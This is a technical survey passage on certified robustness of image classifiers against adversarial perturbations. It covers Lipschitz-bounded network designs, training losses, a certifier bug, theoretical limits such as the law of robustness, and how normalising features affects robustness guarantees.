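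### Why plain ReLU is a poor fit

Orthogonal layers preserve a vector's length, but ReLU can remove much of it. For example, ReLU turns the vector (3, −2) into (3, 0), so small changes to the second number don't affect the output.

Limiting the norm of every layer can reduce a network's slope more than necessary. For example, the absolute value function has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, and an ordinary network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The layer that produces x and −x and the layer that adds the two results each have norm √2. Dividing both layers by √2 guarantees that the network is 1-Lipschitz, but it also reduces the output to |x|/2. If a classifier compared this output with a threshold, halving the threshold too would preserve the decision boundaries, but every certified radius would be half as large. According to Brau and colleagues, no plain stack of ReLU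 layers with this limit on their norms can represent the absolute value function at full slope.

GroupSort fixes this by sorting the numbers within small groups. With groups of two, it puts the larger number first, so (−2, 3) becomes (3, −2) and both values are kept. To compute the absolute value, the network turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), sorts the pair to get (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), then subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. The result is |x|, and every step has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

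Cem Anil and co-workers proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the l-infinity norm and does not carry over directly to the l2 norm. LipNeXt uses a function related to GroupSort, which takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the others unchanged.

ReLU can also work well in a residual layer, which adds its result to its own input. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use the layer

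x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Its slope is I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀDW, where D again records which units are active. The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric and its eigenvalues lie between 0 and ‖W‖². The slope's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, so the layer cannot increase the distance between two inputs. For example, a layer with one input, W = 1 and b = 0 computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at 0. In 2025, Murari and co-workers proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed, bounded set of inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no such proof for networks with several outputs.

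### Training for large radii

Because a 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, the training loss has to reward margins that are large enough for the intended radius. A common choice is

−t · log p_y, with p = softmax((F(x) − m·e_y)/t),

where e_y has a 1 for the right class y and zeros elsewhere. Before the softmax, the loss subtracts an offset m from the right class's score and divides all the scores by a temperature t.

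Because of the offset, the correct class's score must be m higher than another class's for the two to count as equal. To aim for an l2 radius of 36/255 with L = 1, the designer can set m = √2 × 36/255, or about 0.20.

The temperature t controls how quickly the loss flattens once an image's lead exceeds the offset m. With two classes, an offset of 0.2 and a lead of 0.3, raising the lead slightly lowers the loss by 0.48 per unit of lead at t = 1, but by only 0.12 at t = 0.05. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps increasing leads that are already sufficient, while training at a low temperature focuses on images that fall short. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower accuracy on unaltered images.

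Two other methods build the certificate into the loss more directly. GloRo, by Klas Leino and co-workers, adds an extra class that gets the highest score whenever the network's answer cannot be certified at the chosen radius. Fazlyab and colleagues divide the lead over each rival class by an upper bound on that lead's Lipschitz constant. The smallest of these ratios is a certified radius, and their loss penalises small values of a smooth approximation to this radius.

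Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a limited slope cannot have large margins everywhere, so its loss should not keep enlarging the ones that are already large. Their logit annealing loss multiplies the formula with offset and temperature by an extra factor:

−t · (1 − p_y)^a · log p_y.

With a = 2, the factor is 0.25 for an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.9. Images that already have large margins therefore affect training less.

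The argument for the new loss includes a theorem that limits how well a family of functions can fit random labels. The upper bound is proportional to L times the average length of the training images, divided by the required margin. For CIFAR-10 images and realistic margins, the bound is far more than 1. The quantity it limits can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, and the case for the new loss rests on the experiments.

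The experimental gains are modest. On CIFAR-100, logit annealing raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with ordinary cross-entropy to 0.284. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, it raised a baseline network's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. For the larger BRONet on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy by 0.4 points at 36/255 but lowered it by half a point at 108/255.

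### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy at three l2 radii, all in per cent. "Generated" means the training set also included images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. All the BRONet results use logit annealing.

| Test set | Network | Parameters | Extra images | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
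| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | none | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | none | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | generated | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | none | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
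| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt has the highest figure in every column it appears in, but much of its lead is in accuracy on unaltered images. When trained on CIFAR-10 with generated images, it beats BRONet by 5.5 points on unaltered images but by only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small training set. An older network, AOL, reaches 49.0% at that radius without extra data, but it gets only 71.6% of unaltered images right.

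On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues also trained a separate LipNeXt for an l2 radius of 1. It correctly classified 41.0% of the unaltered test images and certified 22.4% of them. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%. Researchers often use this radius for randomised smoothing, which certifies a classifier by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the input.

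Adversarial training scores higher, but on a different test. Brau and colleagues put the best empirical robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A trend fitted to such experiments levels off at about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach.

The 74% is not directly comparable with the certified figures in the table, because the norms, the radii and the kind of evidence all differ. An l2 radius of 108/255 is about 0.42, whereas an l-infinity change of 8/255 can have an l2 length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. If an attacker spreads a change evenly over the image, the l2 radius of 108/255 allows a change of less than 2/255 per value, and 36/255 allows about 0.65/255. But the l2 radius of 108/255 also allows an attacker to change a single value by 108/255, which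 the l-infinity limit forbids. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a network would pass the other.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the l-infinity norm, which allows a closer comparison. At a radius of 8/255, the best network in its comparison, SortNet, certifies 40.4% of the test images, with 54.8% accuracy on unaltered ones. The paper's own method certifies 35.8% at that radius and 65.1% at 2/255. The best certified accuracy at 8/255 is therefore about 34 points below the best accuracy under attack at the same radius and in the same norm. Untried attacks may explain some of this gap, but the networks also differ in training data and in how much accuracy they lose on unaltered images.

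### When the computed bound is wrong

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that computes L. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a serious bug in the software that Leino's group had released with GloRo. They trained an MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. Then they repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. In a ReLU network these changes largely cancel out, so the true Lipschitz constant hardly moved. But the software mishandled layers with small weights and computed a constant that was far too small.

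As a result, it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the software had certified, so the true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. Someone could exploit the bug by publishing a fragile model and inviting others to check its robustness with the faulty program.

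The program applied the theorem about margin and slope with the wrong L, so the error did not come from the theorem itself. The program also certified any input whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though such an input is exactly on a decision boundary. Rounding errors could make it compute a constant of zero for networks with very small weights.

Another problem is the method many programs use to find a layer's norm, power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv, and takes ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ as the norm. This ratio approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. For example, a matrix that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged has norm 2, but the estimate starting from (1, 1) is 1.58, and one more step gives 1.96.

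Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix W with WᵀW n times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes n further square roots. For the same matrix, it gives 2.24 when n = 0 and 2.03 when n = 1. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language that checks proofs about code, and used exact fractions to avoid rounding errors in the certification.

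The corrections made little difference for networks properly trained with Leino's method. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the verified program certified the answers for 95.74% of test images, compared with 95.76% for the original. On CIFAR-10 at 0.141, close to the 36/255 in the table, its certified accuracy was 35.95%, about 0.2 points below the original program's. But the verified program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without offsets, and the CIFAR-10 network it checked classified just 57.7% of unaltered images correctly. LipNeXt is far larger and trains with 16-bit numbers, so Brau and colleagues warn that whether its bound is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

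## How smooth can an accurate classifier be?

The best 1-Lipschitz networks misclassify more unaltered images than ordinary networks do, and they can certify only some of their correct answers. The distances between images in the standard datasets suggest that these shortcomings are avoidable. They would be unavoidable if images of different classes were almost identical, because any accurate classifier would then have to be steep between them.

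### A classifier built from distances

Suppose that any two inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, write down a classifier for this case. Let d_i(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of class i. The classifier computes one score per class,

f_i(x) = d_i(x)/r,

and chooses the class with the smallest score.

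Moving x by some amount cannot change its distance to a class by more than that amount, so no score has a slope above 1/r. If x belongs to class y, then f_y is 0 and every other score is at least 2r/r = 2. Changing x by less than r raises f_y by less than 1 and lowers the other scores by less than 1, so y still has the smallest score. The classifier therefore labels every member of every class correctly, even after any change smaller than r.

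With two classes, a single score is enough:

f(x) = ( d₋(x) − d₊(x) ) / 2r.

It is at least 1 for members of the positive class and at most −1 for members of the negative class, and its slope is again at most 1/r. If the closest members of the two classes are exactly 2r apart, no function can do this with a smaller slope, because its value must change by at least 2 over a distance of 2r. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) makes the converse point that training examples of different classes that are very close together force a large Lipschitz constant near them.

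Bounding this classifier's output does not weaken its guarantee. Replacing scores above 1 with 1 and scores below −1 with −1 cannot increase the slope, and every member of a class still has a score of 1 or −1. With several classes, capping each score at 2 works the same way. The cap adds no robustness either, because the radius r depends only on the distance between the classes.

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in the l-infinity norm. The table gives the smallest distance between images with different labels, and the radius r that the training images would allow. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes.

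| Dataset | Usual attack size | Between training images | Test to training images | Radius r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

For CIFAR-10, r is about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. The SVHN figure leaves out three training images, two copies of the same picture with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases.

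The l2 distances between classes are also large. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) found in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. A classifier built from distances could certify a radius of half that distance, 2.29, for all of these images, whereas LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of test images at a radius of 0.42.

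Dimitris Tsipras and co-workers had earlier constructed a problem in which every highly accurate classifier is vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that problem overlap, and that the result holds only for attacks at least as large as the distance between the class averages. Neither condition holds for the image datasets they measured.

### Why separation is not enough

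Computing d_i(x) requires knowing every possible image in class i, including those nobody has collected. A training set only lets a designer measure the distance to the nearest training image, and a new photograph of a dog may well be closer to a training image of a cat. Huster and colleagues warn that their version of the construction would probably generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues note that their measurements cover finite datasets, so closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in them.

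Even well-separated classes can be practically impossible to learn robustly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this with inputs whose first d − 1 numbers are each 1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary rule φ turns these numbers into the label, and the last number is the label times a tiny δ. Inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one of the first d − 1 numbers, so there is a classifier that is robust to any change smaller than 1.

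A classifier can get perfect accuracy by reading the sign of the last number, but an attacker can erase that sign with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to learn φ instead, and the value of φ for one pattern gives no information about its value for another. With d = 23, there are about 4.2 million patterns, so 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. The classifier can only guess the rest, which limits its robust accuracy to about 50.6% on average.

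A large enough training set would solve the problem. Prach and Lampert show that if a classifier robust to l-infinity changes of size δ exists, then 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples, where d is the input dimension, are enough for nearest-neighbour classification to reach 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2. For images the size of CIFAR-10's and δ = 8/255, this is about 10^4,625 examples. Labels on real images follow a far more regular pattern than an arbitrary rule, so far fewer examples should be enough, but the theorem doesn't give that number.

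The networks Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had the same difficulty with new images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, adversarial training gave about 93% accuracy on the training images but 43.5% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised accuracy on attacked test images from 48.6% to 52.3% for one version of TRADES but did not help ordinary adversarial training.

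They also estimated the steepest slope near each test image. The average was 426 for a normally trained network, which had 0% accuracy under attack. An input-gradient penalty reduced the slope to 28.5 and raised accuracy under attack to 21.3%. A mild version of TRADES had almost the same slope, 28.0, but its accuracy under attack was 43.7%. Larger margins may explain the difference.

### How the loss trades accuracy for robustness

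Limiting a network's slope to 1 does not restrict its decision boundary, because almost any two-class boundary has a signed distance function, whose slope never exceeds 1. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce this function for a Koch snowflake, a curve covered in ever smaller spikes. In practice, the boundary a network learns depends heavily on the loss.

For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, their loss is

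log(1 + exp(−s·y·f(x))),

where s is the scale, the inverse of the temperature as defined earlier. (Béthune and colleagues call s itself the temperature.) Only the product s·f(x) matters, so training a 1-Lipschitz network with scale s is equivalent to training an s-Lipschitz network with a scale of 1.

When s is small, the loss is approximately log 2 − s·y·f(x)/2. Minimising it maximises the average of y·f(x), which is the average certified radius if wrong answers count as negative. When s is large (a low temperature), training mainly corrects errors.

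Four groups of inputs on a line show the effect. The negative class has 45% of the data at x = 0 and 5% at x = 2, while the positive class has 5% at x = 1 and 45% at x = 3. The linear score x − 1.5 classifies the two large groups correctly with a radius of 1.5 but gets both small groups wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. A zigzag score with values −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, in order of x, classifies all four groups correctly, but its radius is only 0.5. Both scores are 1-Lipschitz. The linear score has the lower average loss at s = 1 (0.28 against 0.47), but the zigzag has the lower loss at s = 10 (0.007 against 0.50).

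Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default setting s = 1 for 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for inaccuracy. With well-chosen loss settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network with 400,000 parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Other settings made it more robust but less accurate.

### The law of robustness

A network may also be steep because it has too few parameters to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input numbers each, and a network with p parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and include random noise with variance σ². If the network's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by some amount ε, then it has fitted part of the noise, and with high probability

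L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

The theorem requires noisy labels, since without noise a small, smooth network might compute the right answer. It also requires that the parameters have limited size and that small changes to them have limited effects on the output. Without these limits, a single parameter with enough digits could select any function from an enormous list.

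The last assumption, isoperimetry, concerns the inputs. It requires every L-Lipschitz function f to be close to its average on almost all of them:

P( |f(x) − average| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp( −dt²/(2cL²) ),

for some constant c. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this, and the theorem also covers mixtures of several such distributions.

The proof starts with a single function and random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function cannot be near 1 on a sizeable share of inputs and near −1 on another sizeable share. One of these two regions has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This bound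 is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore ε/σ and the hidden factors, a network with a million parameters would need an L of at least about 12, while one with 154 million could have L near 1. These values assume inputs scaled so that typical distances between them are about 1. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, which lowers the effective d.

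Bubeck and Sellke make a similar estimate for MNIST, which they call highly speculative. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, they predict that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry's group, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images. The usual thousand-class version has about 1.3 million training images, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 1 to 10 billion. LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, is within that range.

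Bounding the output does not weaken the law. The proof begins by clipping every function to the range from −1 to 1, which can only improve the fit to labels in that range and cannot increase the slope. A tighter bound allows a smaller L only by shrinking the margins. If outputs and labels are both ten times smaller, the minimum L is also ten times smaller, and the certified radius is still at most of the order of √(p/(nd)). Von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers and similarly conclude that a network with too few parameters that fits its training data either has a large Lipschitz constant or makes low-confidence predictions.

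For any distribution of inputs in a bounded space, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a weaker lower bound on L, of order √(n/p), without the factor d. It also proves that to fit all the noisy labels, a function of any size needs L of at least order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so this bound barely restricts L.

The law also applies only to a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so a large L does not mean that the function is steep near most inputs. The law does not apply if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise.

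A network large enough to fit noise smoothly is still not robust on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack of size ρ can raise the mean squared training error of a network with Lipschitz constant L from E to at most (√E + Lρ)². On new data, the error cannot fall below the noise variance σ², even without an attack. With σ = 0.5, E = 0, L = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data.

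### Limits that come from the layers

Huster and colleagues argued that ReLU networks with limits on their layer norms can represent too few functions. They used the l-infinity norm, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding into any one unit. Computing |x| with two ReLU units then requires layers whose norms multiply to 2, although the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1.

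They prove that no ReLU network can compute |x| if its layer norms multiply to less than 2. Along a line through the inputs, they add up all the changes in the output's slope, then add the size of the slope at each end. For |x|, this total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If the layer norms multiply to k, the total can be at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. Curves that oscillate need a much larger k. Ten full waves of a sine whose slope never exceeds 1 require a k of at least about 20.

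Béthune and colleagues answer that this limit does not reduce accuracy, because rescaling the scores does not change the decision boundary. The limit does shrink the certificates of plain ReLU networks, but using GroupSort avoids this.

Huster and colleagues also thought that Lipschitz networks were failing to fit even their training data, because the networks' certificates were similar for training and validation images. But with better layers, Prach and Lampert found that a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network could certify almost every CIFAR-10 training image at an l2 radius of 1, although it did much worse on test images.

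*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) identifies an obstacle in the l-infinity norm that no choice of activation function can remove. The obstacle applies to networks that alternate linear layers of norm at most 1 with a 1-Lipschitz function applied to each unit separately. Suppose such a network takes d inputs, each 0 or 1, and must decide whether any of them is 1. Any two different input vectors are 1 apart in this norm, so a classifier built from distances certifies a radius of 1/2.

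The network cannot come close to this. The absolute values of the weights into a first-layer unit add up to at most 1, so switching one input from 0 to 1 changes that unit by at most 1/d, averaged over the d inputs. The activation function cannot enlarge the change, and the absolute values of the weights into each later unit also add up to at most 1, so the same limit applies at every layer and to the final scores. For at least one switch, the margin before or after it is therefore at most 1/d, which gives a certified radius of at most 1/(2d). For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this radius is about 0.0006, while the usual attack sizes are 0.1 and 0.3.

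Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for every non-constant rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as a majority vote. The limit applies to datasets chosen to be difficult, but MNIST images resemble these binary inputs because most of their pixels are close to black or white.

Units that compare their inputs avoid this problem. The maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the number that changes most, so it is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm. It also solves the example perfectly, because it rises from 0 to 1 as soon as any input does. GroupSort with groups of two needs successive rounds of comparisons to find a maximum, which takes about ten layers for 784 inputs. A unit that computes the l-infinity distance between its input and a stored vector can find the maximum in one step, and two layers of such units can represent any rule on inputs of 0 and 1.

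SortNet extends this idea by taking a weighted sum of each unit's sorted inputs. To save computation during training, it avoids sorting by setting random inputs to zero and taking the maximum of the rest, which gives the weighted sum on average. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, SortNet certified 93.4% of test images, while a GroupSort network achieved only a trivial score.

### More training data

If 1-Lipschitz networks can fit their training images robustly but fail on new ones, more images should help. Prach and Lampert trained such networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, making more passes through the smaller sets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the training data raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less.

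At that rate, raising LipNeXt's accuracy from 73.2% to 90% would take about ten times as many images, and probably more, because the gains shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Béthune and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz network's training loss approaches its test loss as the dataset grows, but they don't say how quickly. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the network needed more images to close the gap when the scale s was larger.

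Prach and Lampert also tested whether CIFAR-10 resembles their theoretical example, where the easiest clue to the label is too faint for a robust classifier to use. They split the images into 3,072 directions, ordered by how much the images vary along each. Without the first 512 directions, only about 2% of the variation remains, yet an ordinary network classified about 85% of test images correctly. The last 1,024 directions hold 0.02% of the variation, too little for a robust classifier to use even on the training images, but an ordinary network reached 39% accuracy.

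They then removed only directions 17 to 512, leaving the strongest and faintest directions. An ordinary network kept 86% accuracy on this version of the dataset, while robust training gave only 35% robust accuracy on the test images.

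## Does confining the output to a sphere make a network smoother?

A bounded output can still change arbitrarily fast. The function tanh(kx) stays between −1 and 1 for every k, but its slope at x = 0 is k. With k = 1000, moving x from −0.002 to 0.002 takes the output from −0.96 to 0.96. Fixing the output's length doesn't limit its rate of change either. The point (cos kx, sin kx) always lies on a circle of radius 1, but it moves a distance of k along that circle for each unit change in x.

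A bound does limit how much the output can differ between distant inputs. Two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, so for inputs a distance d apart, the ratio of output change to input change is at most 2/d. For two images 4.58 apart, a typical distance between CIFAR-10 classes, this maximum is 0.44. For an attack with an l2 size of 36/255, it is about 14, and it grows without limit as the input change shrinks. The bound is therefore weakest for the small changes that attackers use.

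### What dividing by the length does to distances

Normalisation is the function N(z) = z/‖z‖, defined for every vector except zero. Write u for N(z) and move z by a tiny step h. The step itself adds h/‖z‖ to the output. It also changes the length of z by u·h, and dividing by the new length takes away u(u·h)/‖z‖. The Jacobian of N is therefore

(I − uuᵀ)/‖z‖.

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of the step that points along u. Making z longer or shorter therefore has no effect on the output, while a small step perpendicular to z is multiplied by 1/‖z‖. With two or more features, the slope of N at z is exactly 1/‖z‖. For a feature vector of length 20 the slope is 0.05, and for one of length 0.01 it is 100. Normalisation thus flattens a network where its feature vectors are long (which also shrinks the gradients that attacks follow) and steepens it where they are short.

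The same pattern holds for vectors that are far apart. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them, so

‖N(a) − N(b)‖² = 2 − 2a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖).

Expanding ‖a − b‖² gives 2a·b = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖². Substituting this and collecting terms gives

‖N(a) − N(b)‖² = ( ‖a − b‖² − (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² ) / ( ‖a‖‖b‖ ).

The numerator is the squared distance between the vectors minus the squared difference in their lengths, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Take a = (0.01, 0) and b = (0, 0.01), which are 0.014 apart. The squared distance between the normalised vectors is 0.0002/0.0001 = 2, so they are √2, or 1.41, apart. Normalising has increased the distance a hundredfold. For (10, 0) and (0, 10), it reduces the distance tenfold.

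N maps (t, 0) and (−t, 0) to points 2 apart, however small t is, so it has no global Lipschitz constant. It does have one on any set of vectors that stays away from zero, as *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) also notes. If every vector has length at least ρ, the identity shows that N increases distances by a factor of at most 1/ρ. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a defence for AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, proves a bound twice as large, 2/ρ, by treating the changes in direction and length separately.

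### A mistaken proof of robustness

*Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) bases a robustness argument on normalisation. Its method trains a network one layer at a time, without sending errors back through the whole network. Each layer normalises its output and compares the result with a unit-length prototype for each class.

An appendix splits a layer into a linear step Wh + b, normalisation and scoring, and gives these steps Lipschitz constants of ‖W‖, 1 and 1. It assumes only that the vector being normalised isn't zero. It concludes that each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖W‖, and that this stability is built into the architecture and needs no explicit regularisation.

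The nonzero vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are a counterexample, because normalisation moves them a hundred times farther apart. Another appendix of the same paper gives the correct Jacobian, including the factor of 1/‖f‖ for a vector f.

Rescaling the weights also shows that the conclusion must be wrong. Multiplying W and b by 0.01 doesn't change the direction of Wh + b, so the layer's normalised output stays the same for every input, but the claimed constant ‖W‖ falls by a factor of 100. If that constant were valid, repeating the rescaling would prove that every such layer has a constant of zero and ignores its input.

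The scoring step has a smaller problem. A constant of 1 is correct for the score of one class, but if the prototypes nearly coincide, a list of C scores can change up to √C times as fast as the normalised vector, or up to 3.2 times as fast with ten classes.

Normalisation is 1-Lipschitz if every vector it receives has a length of at least 1. To repair the argument, a designer could prove a minimum length ρ for all inputs and use ‖W‖/ρ as the constant of the first two steps. Measuring the lengths on test images isn't enough, because an attack could shorten the features. But if the feature extractor has a known Lipschitz constant L, changing the input by δ shortens them by at most L‖δ‖. For example, if L = 1 and an input has features of length 5, every input within a distance of 1 from it has features of length at least 4, so the slope of N there is at most 1/4.

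The designer could also divide by √(‖z‖² + ε) for some fixed ε, which limits the slope to 1/√ε but leaves short vectors inside the sphere. Projecting onto the unit ball, as *LipSim* (2023) does, is 1-Lipschitz everywhere.

The paper reports no attacks on its networks, so it offers no experimental evidence of robustness either. Its fully connected networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 do not keep their outputs on the sphere. They multiply the cosine scores by the feature length and pass unnormalised features to the next layer. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.75% to 61.33%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 27.41% to 21.37%. In these networks, ‖W‖ does limit how fast each class score changes within a layer, because the feature length cancels out and no division takes place. The paper's deeper networks use normalised features.

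### Normalising a trained classifier moves no boundary

If a trained classifier has no biases in its last layer, normalising its features z doesn't change its predicted labels, because this divides all of an input's logits by the same positive number, ‖z‖. For example, if ‖z‖ = 4, logits of 8, 6 and −2 become 2, 1.5 and −0.5.

Tied scores also stay tied, so the decision boundaries don't move. An attack that fools the original classifier also fools the normalised one, even if the slope of the scores is a hundred times smaller. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from normalising during training, as Pang and colleagues do.

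When the scores include offsets, normalising the features can change the predicted label. If the scores are z₁ and z₂ + 1, features of (4, 2) give scores of 4 and 3, so the first class wins. After normalisation, the scores are 0.89 and 1.45, so the second class wins. Normalising the weight vectors can also change the label. With W₁ = (3, 0), W₂ = (0, 1) and features (1, 2), the first class wins by 3 to 2, but after W₁ is shortened to (1, 0), the second class wins by 2 to 1.

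### The guarantee needs the length

Normalisation also discards a number that the robustness guarantee depends on. In feature space, classes y and j tie on the plane at right angles to W_y − W_j. If φ_j is the angle between z and this plane, then z lies at a distance of ‖z‖ sin φ_j from it. An L-Lipschitz feature extractor moves the features by at most L‖δ‖, so y stays ahead of every rival as long as

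‖δ‖ < min_j ‖z‖ sin φ_j / L.

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses this radius with L = 1, written equivalently as the score gap divided by ‖W_y − W_j‖. It normalises the weight vectors but not the features.

Two images can have features that point in the same direction, 30° from the nearest boundary, but have lengths of 4 and 0.1. With L = 1, their certified radii are 2 and 0.05. After normalisation, both images have the same features and scores, so the output can't be used to tell which image is safer. A designer who only has the normalised scores must use the smallest length the features can have for any input. If that is 0.1, the certified radius is 0.05 for both images. Recording ‖z‖ before dividing by it recovers the first image's radius of 2.

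### What a fixed length does provide

Slopes are easier to compare between networks when features and prototypes have length 1 and the scale s is fixed, because the designer can no longer rescale the scores. One class's score can then exceed another's by at most 2s. If this difference can change by up to M per unit of change in the input, no certified radius based on M can exceed 2s/M. For example, a network with s = 1 and M = 100 can certify a radius of at most 0.02.

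A small slope still isn't enough for robustness, because a network could map all images to a patch of the sphere only 0.01 across, where the margins would be tiny too.

Fixing the output's length can also force the network to be steeper. Suppose training places two images of different classes on opposite sides of the sphere. As the input moves in a straight line from one image to the other, the output must follow the surface, where the shortest route is a half circle of length π. If the images are 4.58 apart, the slope must reach at least π/4.58, or 0.69, somewhere along the way. An output that could pass through the inside of the ball would travel a distance of 2, which requires a slope of only 0.44. The difference is smaller when the two outputs are at right angles, because the route along the surface is then only 11% longer than the straight one.

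### When the sphere has too few dimensions

With too few features, it can be impossible for a continuous function to stay on the sphere and still classify correctly. Suppose the inputs lie in a disc of radius 1, and three classes each fill a third of its rim. The network has two features, so normalised features lie on a circle, and the three prototypes are 120° apart. To classify the rim correctly, the network must send each class to the third of the circle around its own prototype, so the output goes once round the circle as the input goes once round the rim.

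If the input's path shrinks gradually from the rim to the centre of the disc, the output's path also changes gradually, so it must still go round the circle once. But when the input's path has shrunk to a point, the output does not move. This is a contradiction, so no continuous function from the disc to the circle can classify the rim correctly.

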